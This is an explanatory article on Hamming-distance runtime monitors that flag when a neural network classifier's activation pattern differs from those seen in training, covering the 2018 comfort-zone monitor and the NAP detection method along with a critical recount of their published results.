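# Hamming-distance checks of whether a neural network's input resembles its training data

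## Neural network decisions, activation patterns and Hamming distance

A neural network classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs, such as camera images, into a fixed list of classes. After training, it picks a class for every input, even one that belongs to none of them. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues point out in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) that the prediction may come with high confidence even when the input is unfamiliar or makes no sense. A Hamming-distance check is one remedy. It runs alongside the network, reduces the network's internal state on the current input to a string of bits, and counts how many bits differ from the closest string recorded from training. If the count is too high, the check warns that the training data do not support the decision.

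In the standard example, a scooter appears in front of a car's camera and the network classifies it as a car. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) uses this case to introduce its check. The scooter activates a combination of neurons that was not recorded for the training images, so the system reports that the decision may be wrong. The system cannot look up the right answer, because nobody labels the road while the car is moving. Error detection at runtime therefore has to be indirect, as the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains. Engineers can compare several sensors, apply physical laws, look for objects that vanish between frames, or examine how the network arrived at its decision, as Hamming-distance checks do.

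### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

Distrusting the network whenever its confidence is low is an alternative, but a classifier's confidence only compares the classes with one another and doesn't measure whether the input resembles the training data. The last layer gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A class *i* with score sᵢ gets a share of e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all classes. With scores of 5, 1 and 0, the top class gets about 97.6%.

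In the tutorial's demonstration, a network that recognises handwritten digits received 10,000 pictures of clothing and chose a digit with at least 95% confidence for about 4,000 of them. The share would surely differ with other pictures, and the tutorial cautions that a single unrelated dataset is a poor basis for designing a monitor. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports the same problem in a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The network's average confidence was 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and still 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, for which every one of its answers is wrong.

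### From neurons to an activation pattern

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight fixed in training, adds them up and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU neuron passes a positive sum through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. It therefore has two states, on and off, and the check records which state each neuron is in. Suppose the six neurons of a small layer compute the sums 2.3, 0.4, −1.1, −0.2, 0.9 and −3.0. After ReLU, the layer's values are 2.3, 0.4, 0, 0, 0.9 and 0. Writing 1 for every value above zero and 0 for the rest gives the layer's activation pattern, 110010. Some monitors apply the same principle with a cut-off other than zero. The pattern doesn't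 record the difference between 2.3 and 0.4, or how far below zero the negative sums were.

Recording only whether each neuron is on or off discards the magnitude of its activation, but the resulting bits take little memory to store and little compute to compare. Cheng and colleagues monitor a layer close to the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features of the image, and interpret each bit as the presence or absence of a feature. *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) adds an argument from training. When a neuron is off for a given training image, the gradient for its weights is zero, so the image does not adjust them. The pattern therefore shows which neurons an image helped to train. This is a reason to expect the bits to be informative, though it does not prove that the magnitudes add nothing.

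Even a layer of 40 neurons has 2⁴⁰ possible activation patterns, about 1.1 trillion, while a typical training set holds tens or hundreds of thousands of images. Most patterns will never occur in training, and some of the missing ones will appear on ordinary inputs.

The on/off states also explain part of the overconfidence. As long as no neuron switches state, the network computes an affine function, meaning that each class score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Hein and colleagues proved that if an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, the neurons eventually stop switching, and each score then changes at a constant rate. In almost every direction, one class has the highest rate, so its lead over the others grows without limit and softmax pushes its confidence towards 100%. The theorem needs only the weak condition that no two classes share the same weights in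 such a region. Pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to valid images. Still, when the researchers scaled up random noise, a median factor of 8.1 was enough to bring the CIFAR-10 network to 99.9% confidence.

Changing the network can fix this fault. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence. An advantage of checking activation patterns is that the trained network stays unchanged.

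### Counting the bits that differ

The Hamming distance between two bit strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. Suppose the stored set contains two patterns from training, 110010 and 010011, and a new input produces 110110. The new pattern is at distance 1 from the first stored pattern and distance 3 from the second.

| Stored pattern | New pattern | Positions that differ | Hamming distance |
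|---|---|---|---|
| 110010 | 110110 | 4th | 1 |
| 010011 | 110110 | 1st, 4th, 6th | 3 |

The nearest-pattern distance is the smaller of the two, 1. For a new pattern *v* and a stored set *S*, it is the minimum of *d*(*v*, *u*) over all *u* in *S*, where *d* is the Hamming distance. A computer finds each distance by applying exclusive-or to the two strings, which leaves a 1 wherever they differ, and counting the 1s.

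A monitor runs beside the trained network and either accepts its decision or raises an alarm. After an alarm, the wider system might fall back on another sensor or hand a medical image to a doctor. A Hamming-distance monitor accepts a decision if the distance from the input's activation pattern to the nearest stored pattern is at most a set value, called the radius. The pattern 110110 causes an alarm with a radius of 0, because it matches neither stored pattern exactly, but it passes with a radius of 1.

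Even in this small example, the radius greatly affects how many of the 64 possible six-bit patterns the monitor accepts. A radius of 0 accepts only the two stored patterns. A radius of 1 accepts 12, because each stored pattern forms a group of seven with its six neighbours, and the two groups share two members. A radius of 6 accepts every pattern, which makes the monitor useless. Somebody has to choose a value in between, and the right one can't be determined from the distance alone.

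### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. This definition is imprecise because nobody can specify the exact source of a collection of photographs. By convention, researchers treat a dataset's held-out test images as in-distribution. For OOD inputs, they use a different dataset or alter the test images, for instance by adding noise. They call OOD data near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they hardly do. In the benchmark that Yahiaoui and colleagues use, near-OOD inputs for a CIFAR-10 network include similar photographs from other classes, and far-OOD inputs include handwritten digits.

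A network can classify an OOD input correctly and misclassify an in-distribution one. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each. Brightening CIFAR-10 test images to the highest setting cuts the network's accuracy from 93.7% to 37.9%, but it still recognises one washed-out cat. The same network misclassifies an unaltered photograph of a frog. Whether an input counts as OOD can also be arbitrary, as with the images at a milder brightness setting, where the network is still 80.4% accurate.

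The two properties coincide when the input's true class is missing from the network's list. For example, if a network has no class for scooters, every answer it can give for a scooter is an error.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses "out-of-distribution" for inputs that deviate from the training data and "out-of-model-scope" for inputs on which the model fails, wherever they come from. It places the 2018 monitor in the second category, even though the monitor compares inputs with training data, because its inventors judged it by the errors it caught. The same mechanism can serve either purpose, so a success rate means little without knowing which kind of input the evaluators counted.

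### Measuring a monitor

Take 1,000 inputs. The network misclassifies 20 of them, the monitor raises an alarm on 50, and 10 inputs fall into both groups.

| | Network wrong | Network right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| No alarm | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The alarm rate is the share of all inputs that set off an alarm, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that fall on misclassified inputs, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Error recall is the share of misclassified inputs that set off an alarm, here 10 of 20, or 50%.

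In this example, four in five alarms interrupt a correct decision, but the monitor's 20% precision is still ten times the 2% expected from random alarms. The monitor also misses half of the errors. Raising an alarm on every input would catch them all, but with a precision of only 2%, so high recall alone does not show that a monitor is useful. Papers do not always report the alarm rate, precision and recall together. Cheng and colleagues give the first two but not recall, which equals their product divided by the network's error rate, here 5% times 20% divided by 2%, or 50%.

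All these counts depend on a fixed radius. OOD researchers usually compare scores instead, with a higher score for a more unusual input, and summarise them with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution input, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and chance level is 50%. Suppose three in-distribution inputs have nearest-pattern distances of 0, 1 and 2, and two OOD inputs have distances of 1 and 4. Of the six pairs, the OOD input has the larger distance in four, the same distance in one and the smaller distance in one. The AUROC is therefore 4.5 out of 6, or 75%.

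Low confidence can serve as such a score too. For their CIFAR-10 network, Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 85.0% against the house numbers, well above chance. They then searched for noise images that would make the network as confident as possible. Against these images the AUROC was only 3.5%, which means the network was nearly always more confident about the noise than about real test photographs. An AUROC of this kind compares two sources of data, so it doesn't show how many alarms a monitor would raise at a given radius or whether the network's answers were right.

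### Views on what the check is good for

Cheng and colleagues come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. They value the check because a warning proves that no stored pattern lies within the radius of the input's pattern. Olber and colleagues treat the distance to the nearest stored pattern as a detection score, to be judged by how well it separates OOD inputs from familiar ones. Critics say that converting activations to bits discards too much information, and they prefer monitors that keep the neurons' real values, for example by recording each neuron's range in training. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect the network's errors rather than unfamiliar inputs.

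## The formal-methods view: record every pattern seen in training

Researchers in formal methods usually try to prove that a program behaves properly on every input it could get. Cheng and colleagues point out that in 2018 the tools for proving this about neural networks could handle only small ones, and that an expert first had to state which outputs would be dangerous. Their monitor, presented at the DATE conference in 2019, instead checks one input at a time. This approach is called runtime verification, where a second program checks whether the first breaks a stated rule while it runs. Here the rule is that the activation pattern must lie within the radius of a pattern from training. The training data supply the rule, so no expert has to write it, and the network can be any size as long as the monitored neurons are ReLUs.

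### Building the stored set

Engineers build the monitor after training, when the weights no longer change. They pick a layer close to the output and run every training image through the network again. Whenever the network classifies an image correctly, they add the layer's activation pattern to the stored set for that class. A network for the ten digits gets ten stored sets. If it classifies a new image as an 8, the monitor checks the pattern only against the set for 8, even if that pattern is common among 3s.

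The monitor does not store patterns from training images that the network misclassifies. This makes sense, because a monitor that stored them would later accept the same mistakes. In Cheng and colleagues' two experiments, this rule excluded only 0.66% of the training digits and 0.02% of the training traffic signs.

A binary decision diagram (BDD) holds each set of stored patterns as a compact graph that can be searched for a given bit string. Each node stands for one bit. A lookup starts at the top node, follows one branch if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1, and continues until it reaches "stored" or "not stored". It checks each bit at most once, so a lookup for 40 neurons takes at most 40 steps, however many patterns the diagram holds.

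Strings that end in the same way can share nodes, which keeps the diagram small. Its size depends on the order in which the bits are tested. Cheng and colleagues note in their tutorial that finding the best order is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Engineers use rules of thumb to reorder the bits before they deploy the monitor. Olber and colleagues later compared patterns directly on graphics processors instead of using BDDs.

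### Enlarging the set one bit at a time

With a radius of 0, the monitor would raise alarms on many ordinary inputs, so Cheng and colleagues enlarge each stored set by letting one bit at a time take either value.

Suppose the set contains only 001. Freeing the first bit gives -01, where the dash stands for either value, which covers 001 and 101. Freeing the second gives 0-1, which covers 001 and 011, and freeing the third gives 00-, which covers 000 and 001. Together these cover the original pattern and its three neighbours at Hamming distance 1. A second round adds 111, 100 and 010, which are at distance 2. A third round would add 110, the only pattern left, and the monitor would then accept every pattern.

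Logicians call this operation existential quantification. A string belongs to the new set if some value of the freed bit puts it in the old one. BDD software applies the operation to a whole set at once, without listing each pattern's neighbours. Each round needs one operation per neuron, so 40 neurons and a radius of 2 require 80 operations per class, or 800 for all ten digits.

Cheng and colleagues call the enlarged set the network's "comfort zone" for a class. If Z⁰ is the stored set for the class, the zone for radius γ is

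Z^γ = Z^(γ−1) ∪ {*p* : *d*(*p*, *q*) = 1 for some *q* in Z^(γ−1)}

After γ rounds, the zone contains exactly the patterns within Hamming distance γ of at least one pattern recorded in training. A lookup still takes at most one step per neuron, so a larger γ does not slow the monitor in operation.

### Choosing which neurons to monitor

In practice a BDD can handle about 200 variables, and each neuron takes up one. Many layers are wider than that, so Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that matter most for a class. They measure this by the absolute value of the gradient ∂n_c/∂n_i, the rate at which the score n_c for class *c* changes as the value n_i of neuron *i* changes. If the monitored layer comes directly before the output and the output layer applies no activation function, the gradient is the weight that connects neuron *i* to class *c*. The neurons can then be chosen by sorting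 these weights by absolute value.

The monitor ignores whether unmonitored neurons are on or off. In the traffic-sign experiment, it checks 21 of a layer's 84 neurons, so each accepted 21-bit pattern matches 2⁶³ (about nine quintillion) patterns of the full layer. A BDD could have handled all 84 neurons. But the number of monitored neurons also controls how strict the monitor is, much as the radius does, and monitoring all 84 would have raised at least as many alarms at the same radius.

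### How many patterns a radius admits

A stored pattern of *n* bits has *n* neighbours at distance 1, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 at distance 2 and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 at distance 3. For 40 neurons and a radius of 2, the monitor accepts 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns around each stored one, including the stored pattern itself. For 21 neurons and a radius of 3, it accepts 1 + 21 + 210 + 1,330 = 1,562. These are the largest radii Cheng and colleagues tried in their two experiments.

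| Monitor | Neurons | Radius | Patterns accepted around each stored one | All possible patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40 | 2 | 821 | about 1.1 trillion | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| Stop signs | 21 | 3 | 1,562 | 2,097,152 | 1 in 1,343 |

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. If every image left a different pattern and no neighbourhoods overlapped, the ten comfort zones together would hold about 49 million patterns, or 0.0045% of all the patterns 40 neurons can form. Yet 99.4% of new digits produced a pattern inside the zones. The network evidently uses only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns for digits, which gives the method a chance of working.

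### The two experiments

The MNIST network has two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local shapes, followed by layers of 320, 160, 80 and 40 neurons and then ten outputs. It classifies 98.81% of the validation images correctly. Cheng and colleagues monitored all 40 neurons in the last layer before the output.

For the second experiment, they used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. The network has two convolutional layers, layers of 240 and 84 neurons, and 43 outputs, and it classifies 96.73% of the validation images correctly. They built a monitor only for the stop sign, using the 21 neurons described above. In both experiments, they raised the radius step by step and recorded the alarm rate and precision.

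| Monitor | Radius | Alarm rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| GTSRB stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

With a radius of 0, the stop-sign monitor raised an alarm on a third of the images, although the network misclassifies only 3.27% of all signs. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the monitor was too strict. They prefer a radius of 2 for the digits and 3 for the stop signs. At these settings, the monitors raise alarms on fewer than 5% of images, and an alarm is a real reason to doubt the network's classification. For the digits, about one in three alarms was on an image the network misclassified, compared with one in 84 if the alarms had been random.

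The rule for choosing the radius is to keep increasing it until an unseen pattern probably means a wrong answer. This rule is based only on alarm precision and doesn't count the errors that a wider radius misses, so it favours a monitor that rarely raises an alarm. The same validation images were used to choose the radius and to report the results, which may make the results look somewhat better than they should.

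Cheng and colleagues did not test the method on an OOD dataset. The scooter that the network takes for a car is only an illustration, and they did not test their plausible suggestion that frequent alarms would reveal a change in the data. They also did not check whether low softmax confidence would have picked out the same misclassified images.

### Recounting the digits

Cheng and colleagues publish only percentages, so the counts below are inferred, assuming that the validation images are MNIST's usual 10,000 test images. An error rate of 1.19% then means 119 errors. At radius 0, an alarm rate of 7.66% means 766 alarms, and a precision of 10.70% means that 82 of them fell on errors. The other rows also give whole numbers, apart from small rounding differences. The brackets show 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which suit proportions from small samples.

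| Radius | Alarms | Errors caught, of 119 | Alarm precision | Error recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 10.7% (9–13%) | 69% (60–77%) |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 21.9% (17–28%) | 37% (29–46%) |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 31.7% (21–44%) | 16% (10–24%) |

Cheng and colleagues write that their monitors can flag a significant portion of the misclassifications with few false positives, but their results show a trade-off between the two. At radius 0, the monitor flags a large portion of the errors but also raises an alarm on 684 of the 9,881 correct answers (6.9%). At the preferred radius of 2, it raises an alarm on only 41 correct answers (0.4%) but flags just 19 of the 119 errors (16%).

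Subtracting each row from the one above gives the number of images at each distance. These counts support the check better than anything in the published table.

| Nearest-pattern distance | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,234 | 37 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 565 | 38 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 141 | 25 | 17.7% |
| 3 or more | 60 | 19 | 31.7% |

The error rate rises with each step in distance. A digit at distance 3 or more was about 79 times as likely to be misclassified as one whose pattern matched exactly. So for this network the distance helps predict errors, and using a single alarm threshold discards some of that information. The table can't show whether the distance adds information beyond softmax confidence, since a badly written digit may well produce both a rare pattern and low confidence.

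### Recounting the stop signs

The stop-sign results rest on far fewer images. The smallest total that reproduces all four alarm rates is 240, which also reproduces the precisions. This total is again an inference, but the dataset's structure supports it. In *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011) report taking 30 images of each physical sign from a video recorded while driving past it, so 240 images would be exactly eight signs.

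| Radius | Alarms, of 240 images | Alarms on errors | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 8 | 10.1% (5–19%) |
| 1 | 36 | 7 | 19.4% (10–35%) |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 41.2% (22–64%) |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 54.5% (28–79%) |

The best precision in the paper, 54.54%, thus comes from six errors among 11 alarms. The interval of 28% to 79% is too narrow, because the formula treats the images as independent. Thirty pictures of one sign share the same dirt and faded paint and much the same light, so a single hard-to-classify stop sign could account for all six errors.

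We can't calculate the exact error recall because the 3.27% error rate covers all 43 kinds of sign, and Cheng and colleagues do not say how many stop-sign errors the monitor missed at radius 0. There were at least eight errors, so recall at radius 3 is at most 75%.

If the images are eight complete signs, Cheng and colleagues probably selected them by their true label. They would then have compared misread stop signs with the stored patterns for stop signs. A monitor in a car has no access to the true label, so it would have to use the stored patterns for whichever sign the network chose, and the results could be better or worse.

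The figure of 240 also helps estimate how permissive the monitor is. Neither paper states how many stop signs were used for training, but Stallkamp and colleagues divided each class into parts of roughly 50%, 25% and 25%, keeping all images of a physical sign in the same part. The Institut für Neuroinformatik (2011), which maintains the dataset, later merged the first two parts into the official training set. If 240 images are a quarter of the class, the stored patterns come from about 480 images, or about 720 if the merged training set was used. Multiplying these counts by 1,562 shows that the monitor accepts at most roughly 36% of all 21-bit patterns with 480 images, or 54% with 720.

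The true share must be lower, because images of the same sign often produce similar patterns, so their neighbourhoods overlap. Still, the upper bound is about ten thousand times as high as the one for the digits. A radius of 3 on 21 neurons and a radius of 2 on 40 neurons look like similar settings, but they may differ enormously in the share of patterns they accept.

### Uses outside the benchmarks

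Cheng and colleagues also tried their monitor on a system that finds the car in front during automated highway driving. One module draws a box around each vehicle in the camera image, and another finds the edges of the lane. A neural network then selects the box that contains the car ahead or indicates that there is none. The monitor checks this network, which receives the boxes and lane data rather than an image.

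*nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes the set-up more fully. The open-source toolkit contains the monitor and other tools for checking neural networks. The network has a fixed number of slots for boxes, some of which stay empty when there is little traffic, and it must never pick an empty one. An engineer can state this rule in advance, so the toolkit includes a prover for it. The monitor is meant to catch mistakes that nobody has thought to specify. Neither paper reports how often the monitor raised an alarm in this system or whether the alarms were justified, so the case study shows how the check could fit into a car but offers no evidence that it works there.

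In *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) used the toolkit with a network that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They monitored a layer of 512 neurons with a radius of 0. In total, the network misclassified 784 of 3,483 images. The monitor raised 27 alarms, nine of them for misclassified images.

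Error recall was therefore 1.1%. Alarm precision was 33%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 52%. Random alarms would have had a precision of 22.5%, which falls within that interval, so these results don't distinguish the monitor from chance. More than 99% of the images matched a stored 512-bit pattern exactly, so this network evidently produced the same patterns repeatedly. That made the check lenient, despite the wide layer and a radius of 0.

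Sahu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion. They argue that confidence can't identify unknown cases, because the network's average confidence was at least 92% in each group of images without a stored pattern. That is a fair point about unfamiliar patterns, though the network classified 18 of those 27 images correctly. The 122 images whose pattern was stored under both "diseased" and "healthy" deserve more attention. The network misclassified 55 of them (45%), but its average confidence on these images was only 51% to 53%, so the softmax scores already revealed the problem.

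The developers also used the patterns to show doctors training images similar to the patient's, so that the doctors could judge the network's answer for themselves. In a second project, on detecting pedestrians and stopped vehicles in road tunnels, the team left out the monitor because human operators were already checking the results.

### What an alarm proves

The comfort zone for a class contains every pattern recorded from correctly classified training images of that class, plus every pattern within the chosen Hamming radius of a recorded pattern. Formal-methods researchers call such a set a sound over-approximation. An alarm means that the input's pattern lies outside the zone. It therefore guarantees that no correctly classified training image of that class has a pattern within the radius, whatever the source of the input.

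The Hamming-distance monitor never raises an alarm on a training image that the network classified correctly, and it makes no assumption about how neuron values are distributed. A statistical detector doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose engineers assume that a neuron's values follow a bell curve and reject any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. The tutorial explains that 99.7% of values then pass, but only if the assumption is true, and a training image may produce one of the rejected values.

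The proof still holds when the monitor covers only some of the neurons, because two patterns that differ in more than three of the 21 monitored neurons also differ in more than three of the full 84.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) states the guarantee as follows: if an input causes an alarm, no training input is close to it. The proof covers closeness between bit strings, not between the images themselves. The guarantee holds for the simplified monitor in that paper, which stores the patterns of all training images in one set. It does not hold for the 2018 version, where an image from another class, or one that the network misclassified in training, may have exactly the pattern that caused the alarm.

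Nothing comparable holds when the monitor raises no warning, and the network's answer can still be wrong. In the recount above, 37 misclassified digits matched a stored pattern exactly, so the monitor would not have flagged them at any radius.

### Does the guarantee make certification easier?

Cheng and colleagues think a probability estimated from test images is hard to certify, because those images will probably differ from what a car meets on the road and unforeseen events will sometimes occur. The proof behind an alarm doesn't involve probabilities, so it holds for unforeseen events too. *nn-dependability-kit* therefore uses the monitor as evidence about the network's behaviour in operation, as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

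The formal-methods view has merit because an engineer can reproduce every alarm, look up the nearest stored patterns and show an auditor which neurons differ. It would be harder to explain the output of a second neural network trained to spot unusual inputs.

But the guarantee also holds for useless monitors, such as one that uses three neurons chosen at random, or one that never raises an alarm because its radius equals the number of neurons in the layer. Cheng ran into this problem when he tested activation monitors on a laboratory race track, with a network that planned a vehicle's path from camera images. Some monitors had no false alarms but hardly ever raised an alarm. Others raised too many false alarms because tiny changes in daylight produced new patterns, and adding patterns from validation data to the stored set did not solve the problem.

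Cheng considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for automated driving. His best ordinary monitor reached 0.62%, and a construction that allows for worst-case changes to the input lowered this to 0.125%. At ten images per second, which the tutorial calls realistic, a rate of 0.62% still means a false alarm every 16 seconds on average. The monitor raised alarms much more often in darkness, at a construction site and on ice, none of which were in the training data, but Cheng gives no figures for this.

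A certifier would also want to know how many of the network's errors pass without an alarm, which the guarantee doesn't cover. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018), which Cheng wrote with several of the same colleagues, cites ISO 26262, a road-vehicle safety standard that requires engineers to demonstrate that each safety-relevant component meets its safety goals. For the front-car system, such a goal might limit how often the car follows the wrong vehicle. To show that the monitor helps, engineers would need to know how many errors it misses, which they can only estimate from a sample of images.

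Cheng and colleagues also rely on such estimates. To argue that an alarm is a good reason to distrust a decision, they cite precisions of 31.66% and 54.54%, and they assume in a footnote that precision will be the same in operation as in validation if the data do not shift. This is the kind of probabilistic claim that they call hard to certify. They can prove that a pattern is new, but their evidence for acting on an alarm comes from 60 alarms in one experiment and 11 in the other. In their 2023 tutorial, they still see no rigorous method for designing and validating OOD detectors.

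## The detection view: score an input by its nearest training pattern

Olber and colleagues presented NAP (neuron activation pattern) at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. Their method uses the nearest-pattern distance as an OOD score, and they do not try to prove anything about an alarm. They wanted a check for large image classifiers because they considered the 2018 monitor too inefficient for any modern network.

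### Turning a convolutional layer into bits

Large image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide many small filters across the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. In VGG-16, one of the two networks that Olber and colleagues tested, a layer in the middle has 512 channels of 28 × 28 positions, so a pattern with one bit per value would be very long, at 401,408 bits. Yahiaoui and colleagues add that a monitor using such patterns would react too strongly to an object's position in the image.

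NAP therefore pools each channel, reducing its grid to a single number, either the largest value or the average. It then sets the lowest *p*% of the layer's pooled values to 0 and the remaining positive values to 1, so the 401,408 values become a pattern of 512 bits. The cut-off is a percentile rather than zero because a channel's largest value is above zero if the filter responds anywhere in the image.

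Suppose a layer has four channels of 2 × 2 positions and *p* is 50, so only the two highest pooled values become 1.

| Channel | Values | Largest | Bit | Average | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 0, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Max pooling gives the pattern 1100 and average pooling gives 0110. Channel A responded strongly in one spot, which max pooling preserves and averaging dilutes. Olber and colleagues got better results with max pooling and recommend it as the default.

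Under this rule, a bit shows how a channel ranks against the other channels in the same image. If every value in the table were ten times as large, the pattern would stay the same. The formula in the paper describes a different rule, which computes a separate percentile for each channel over a dataset. A bit would then show whether the channel's value is high compared with that channel's values across the dataset. The paper's text and the slides that Olber and colleagues showed at the conference both describe the ranking rule, so anyone who rebuilds the method from the formula alone will get different patterns.

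Fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the previous layer's values, need no pooling, so NAP applies the percentile directly to their neurons.

### Searching the stored set

Olber and colleagues run every training image through the trained network and store its pattern at each layer. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they include images that the network misclassifies. According to the slides, they keep a separate set of patterns for each layer and class, and search only the patterns for the predicted class. For a new image, a graphics processor computes the Hamming distances to all these patterns in parallel and returns the smallest.

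A training set the size of CIFAR-10's has 50,000 images, and storing a 512-bit pattern for each takes 3.2 MB. Storing the same pooled values as 32-bit numbers would take 102.4 MB. A processor handles 64 bits at once, so comparing two patterns takes eight exclusive-or operations (XORs), each followed by a bit count. Comparing the new pattern with all 50,000 takes 400,000 XORs, or 40,000 if there are ten classes of equal size and the search covers only the predicted one.

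This layer has 512 neurons, far more than a BDD can practically handle. But the direct search slows down with every stored pattern, while a BDD lookup does not. For a million training images, each layer would take 64 MB to store and eight million XORs to search. For very large training sets, Olber and colleagues suggest search structures that avoid comparing every pair, though some find the nearest pattern only approximately.

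The direct search also returns the distance itself. A BDD can only show whether a pattern lies within the radius engineers chose when they built it. With NAP, they can change the radius later without rebuilding anything, or rank inputs by distance without using a radius.

### Setting the radii and combining layers

Each layer needs its own radius, because layers differ in length and in how much their patterns vary. To set it, Olber and colleagues measure distances for training images, each compared with all the others, and for a validation set of OOD images. They try every possible radius and keep the one that best splits these distances into two compact groups.

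Cheng and colleagues needed only ordinary validation images to choose a radius. NAP also needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, and it uses them again to choose the percentile, pooling type and layers. A serious concern is that these choices may not suit other kinds of unfamiliar input.

NAP then combines an odd number of layers, between three and nine in the tests. In the voting version, each layer votes "OOD" if its nearest-pattern distance exceeds its radius, and the majority decides. With distances of 40, 15 and 90 and radii of 30, 20 and 60, two of three layers vote "OOD", so the monitor raises an alarm. A second version rescales the distances and radii, subtracts each radius from its distance, and adds up the results. This gives a graded score, in which a single layer with a very large distance can outweigh several others.

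### Does the training argument show that bits are enough?

From the zero gradient of inactive ReLU neurons, Olber and colleagues conclude that binary patterns may represent in-distribution inputs sufficiently and that a detector does not need the activation values. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, prove that the gradient is zero. During training, a weight changes in proportion to the gradient of the error *E*, which the chain rule splits into three factors:

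∂E/∂w = γ · R′(z) · o

Here *o* is the value that reaches the neuron through the weight *w*, *z* is the neuron's sum before ReLU, and γ is the rate at which the error changes with the neuron's output. R′(z), the slope of ReLU, is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so an off neuron makes the whole product zero.

The proof is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. For a neuron that is on, the gradient still contains *o* and γ, which are real numbers. Two training images can switch on the same neurons and still change the weights by very different amounts, so the magnitudes affect what the network learns. The proof also covers only training images, so it doesn't rule out that an OOD input switches on exactly the same neurons as one of them.

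The network in the proof provides a counterexample. Its neurons have no constant term, so multiplying a training image by 1,000 multiplies every sum in the network by 1,000 without changing any signs. The new input has a nearest-pattern distance of 0, although nothing like it occurs in the training data. Comparing real-valued activations would reveal the difference.

The proof also does not fully apply to the bits that NAP uses. It concerns neurons whose value is zero, but with a percentile of 50 or 90, NAP writes 0 for many channels that responded to the image and passed on a gradient. NAP also records the patterns after training, so a neuron that is off for an image at that point may have been on for it earlier in training.

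Olber and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Hanin and Rolnick, who found that ReLU networks use far fewer activation patterns than they could. That sparsity makes a distance check possible, as it did for the digits in the 2018 experiment, but it doesn't show where the patterns of OOD inputs lie. Only experiments can show whether the bits are enough to detect those inputs.

### How NAP compared with its rivals

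Tuning a detector on one kind of OOD data and testing it on the same kind would overstate its performance. Olber and colleagues therefore follow the OD-test protocol of Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, which uses three datasets in each experiment: one to train the network, a second to tune the detector, and a third to supply the OOD images for the test. For example, the radii for a CIFAR-10 network might be tuned on handwritten digits, and the detector then tested on photographs from another collection.

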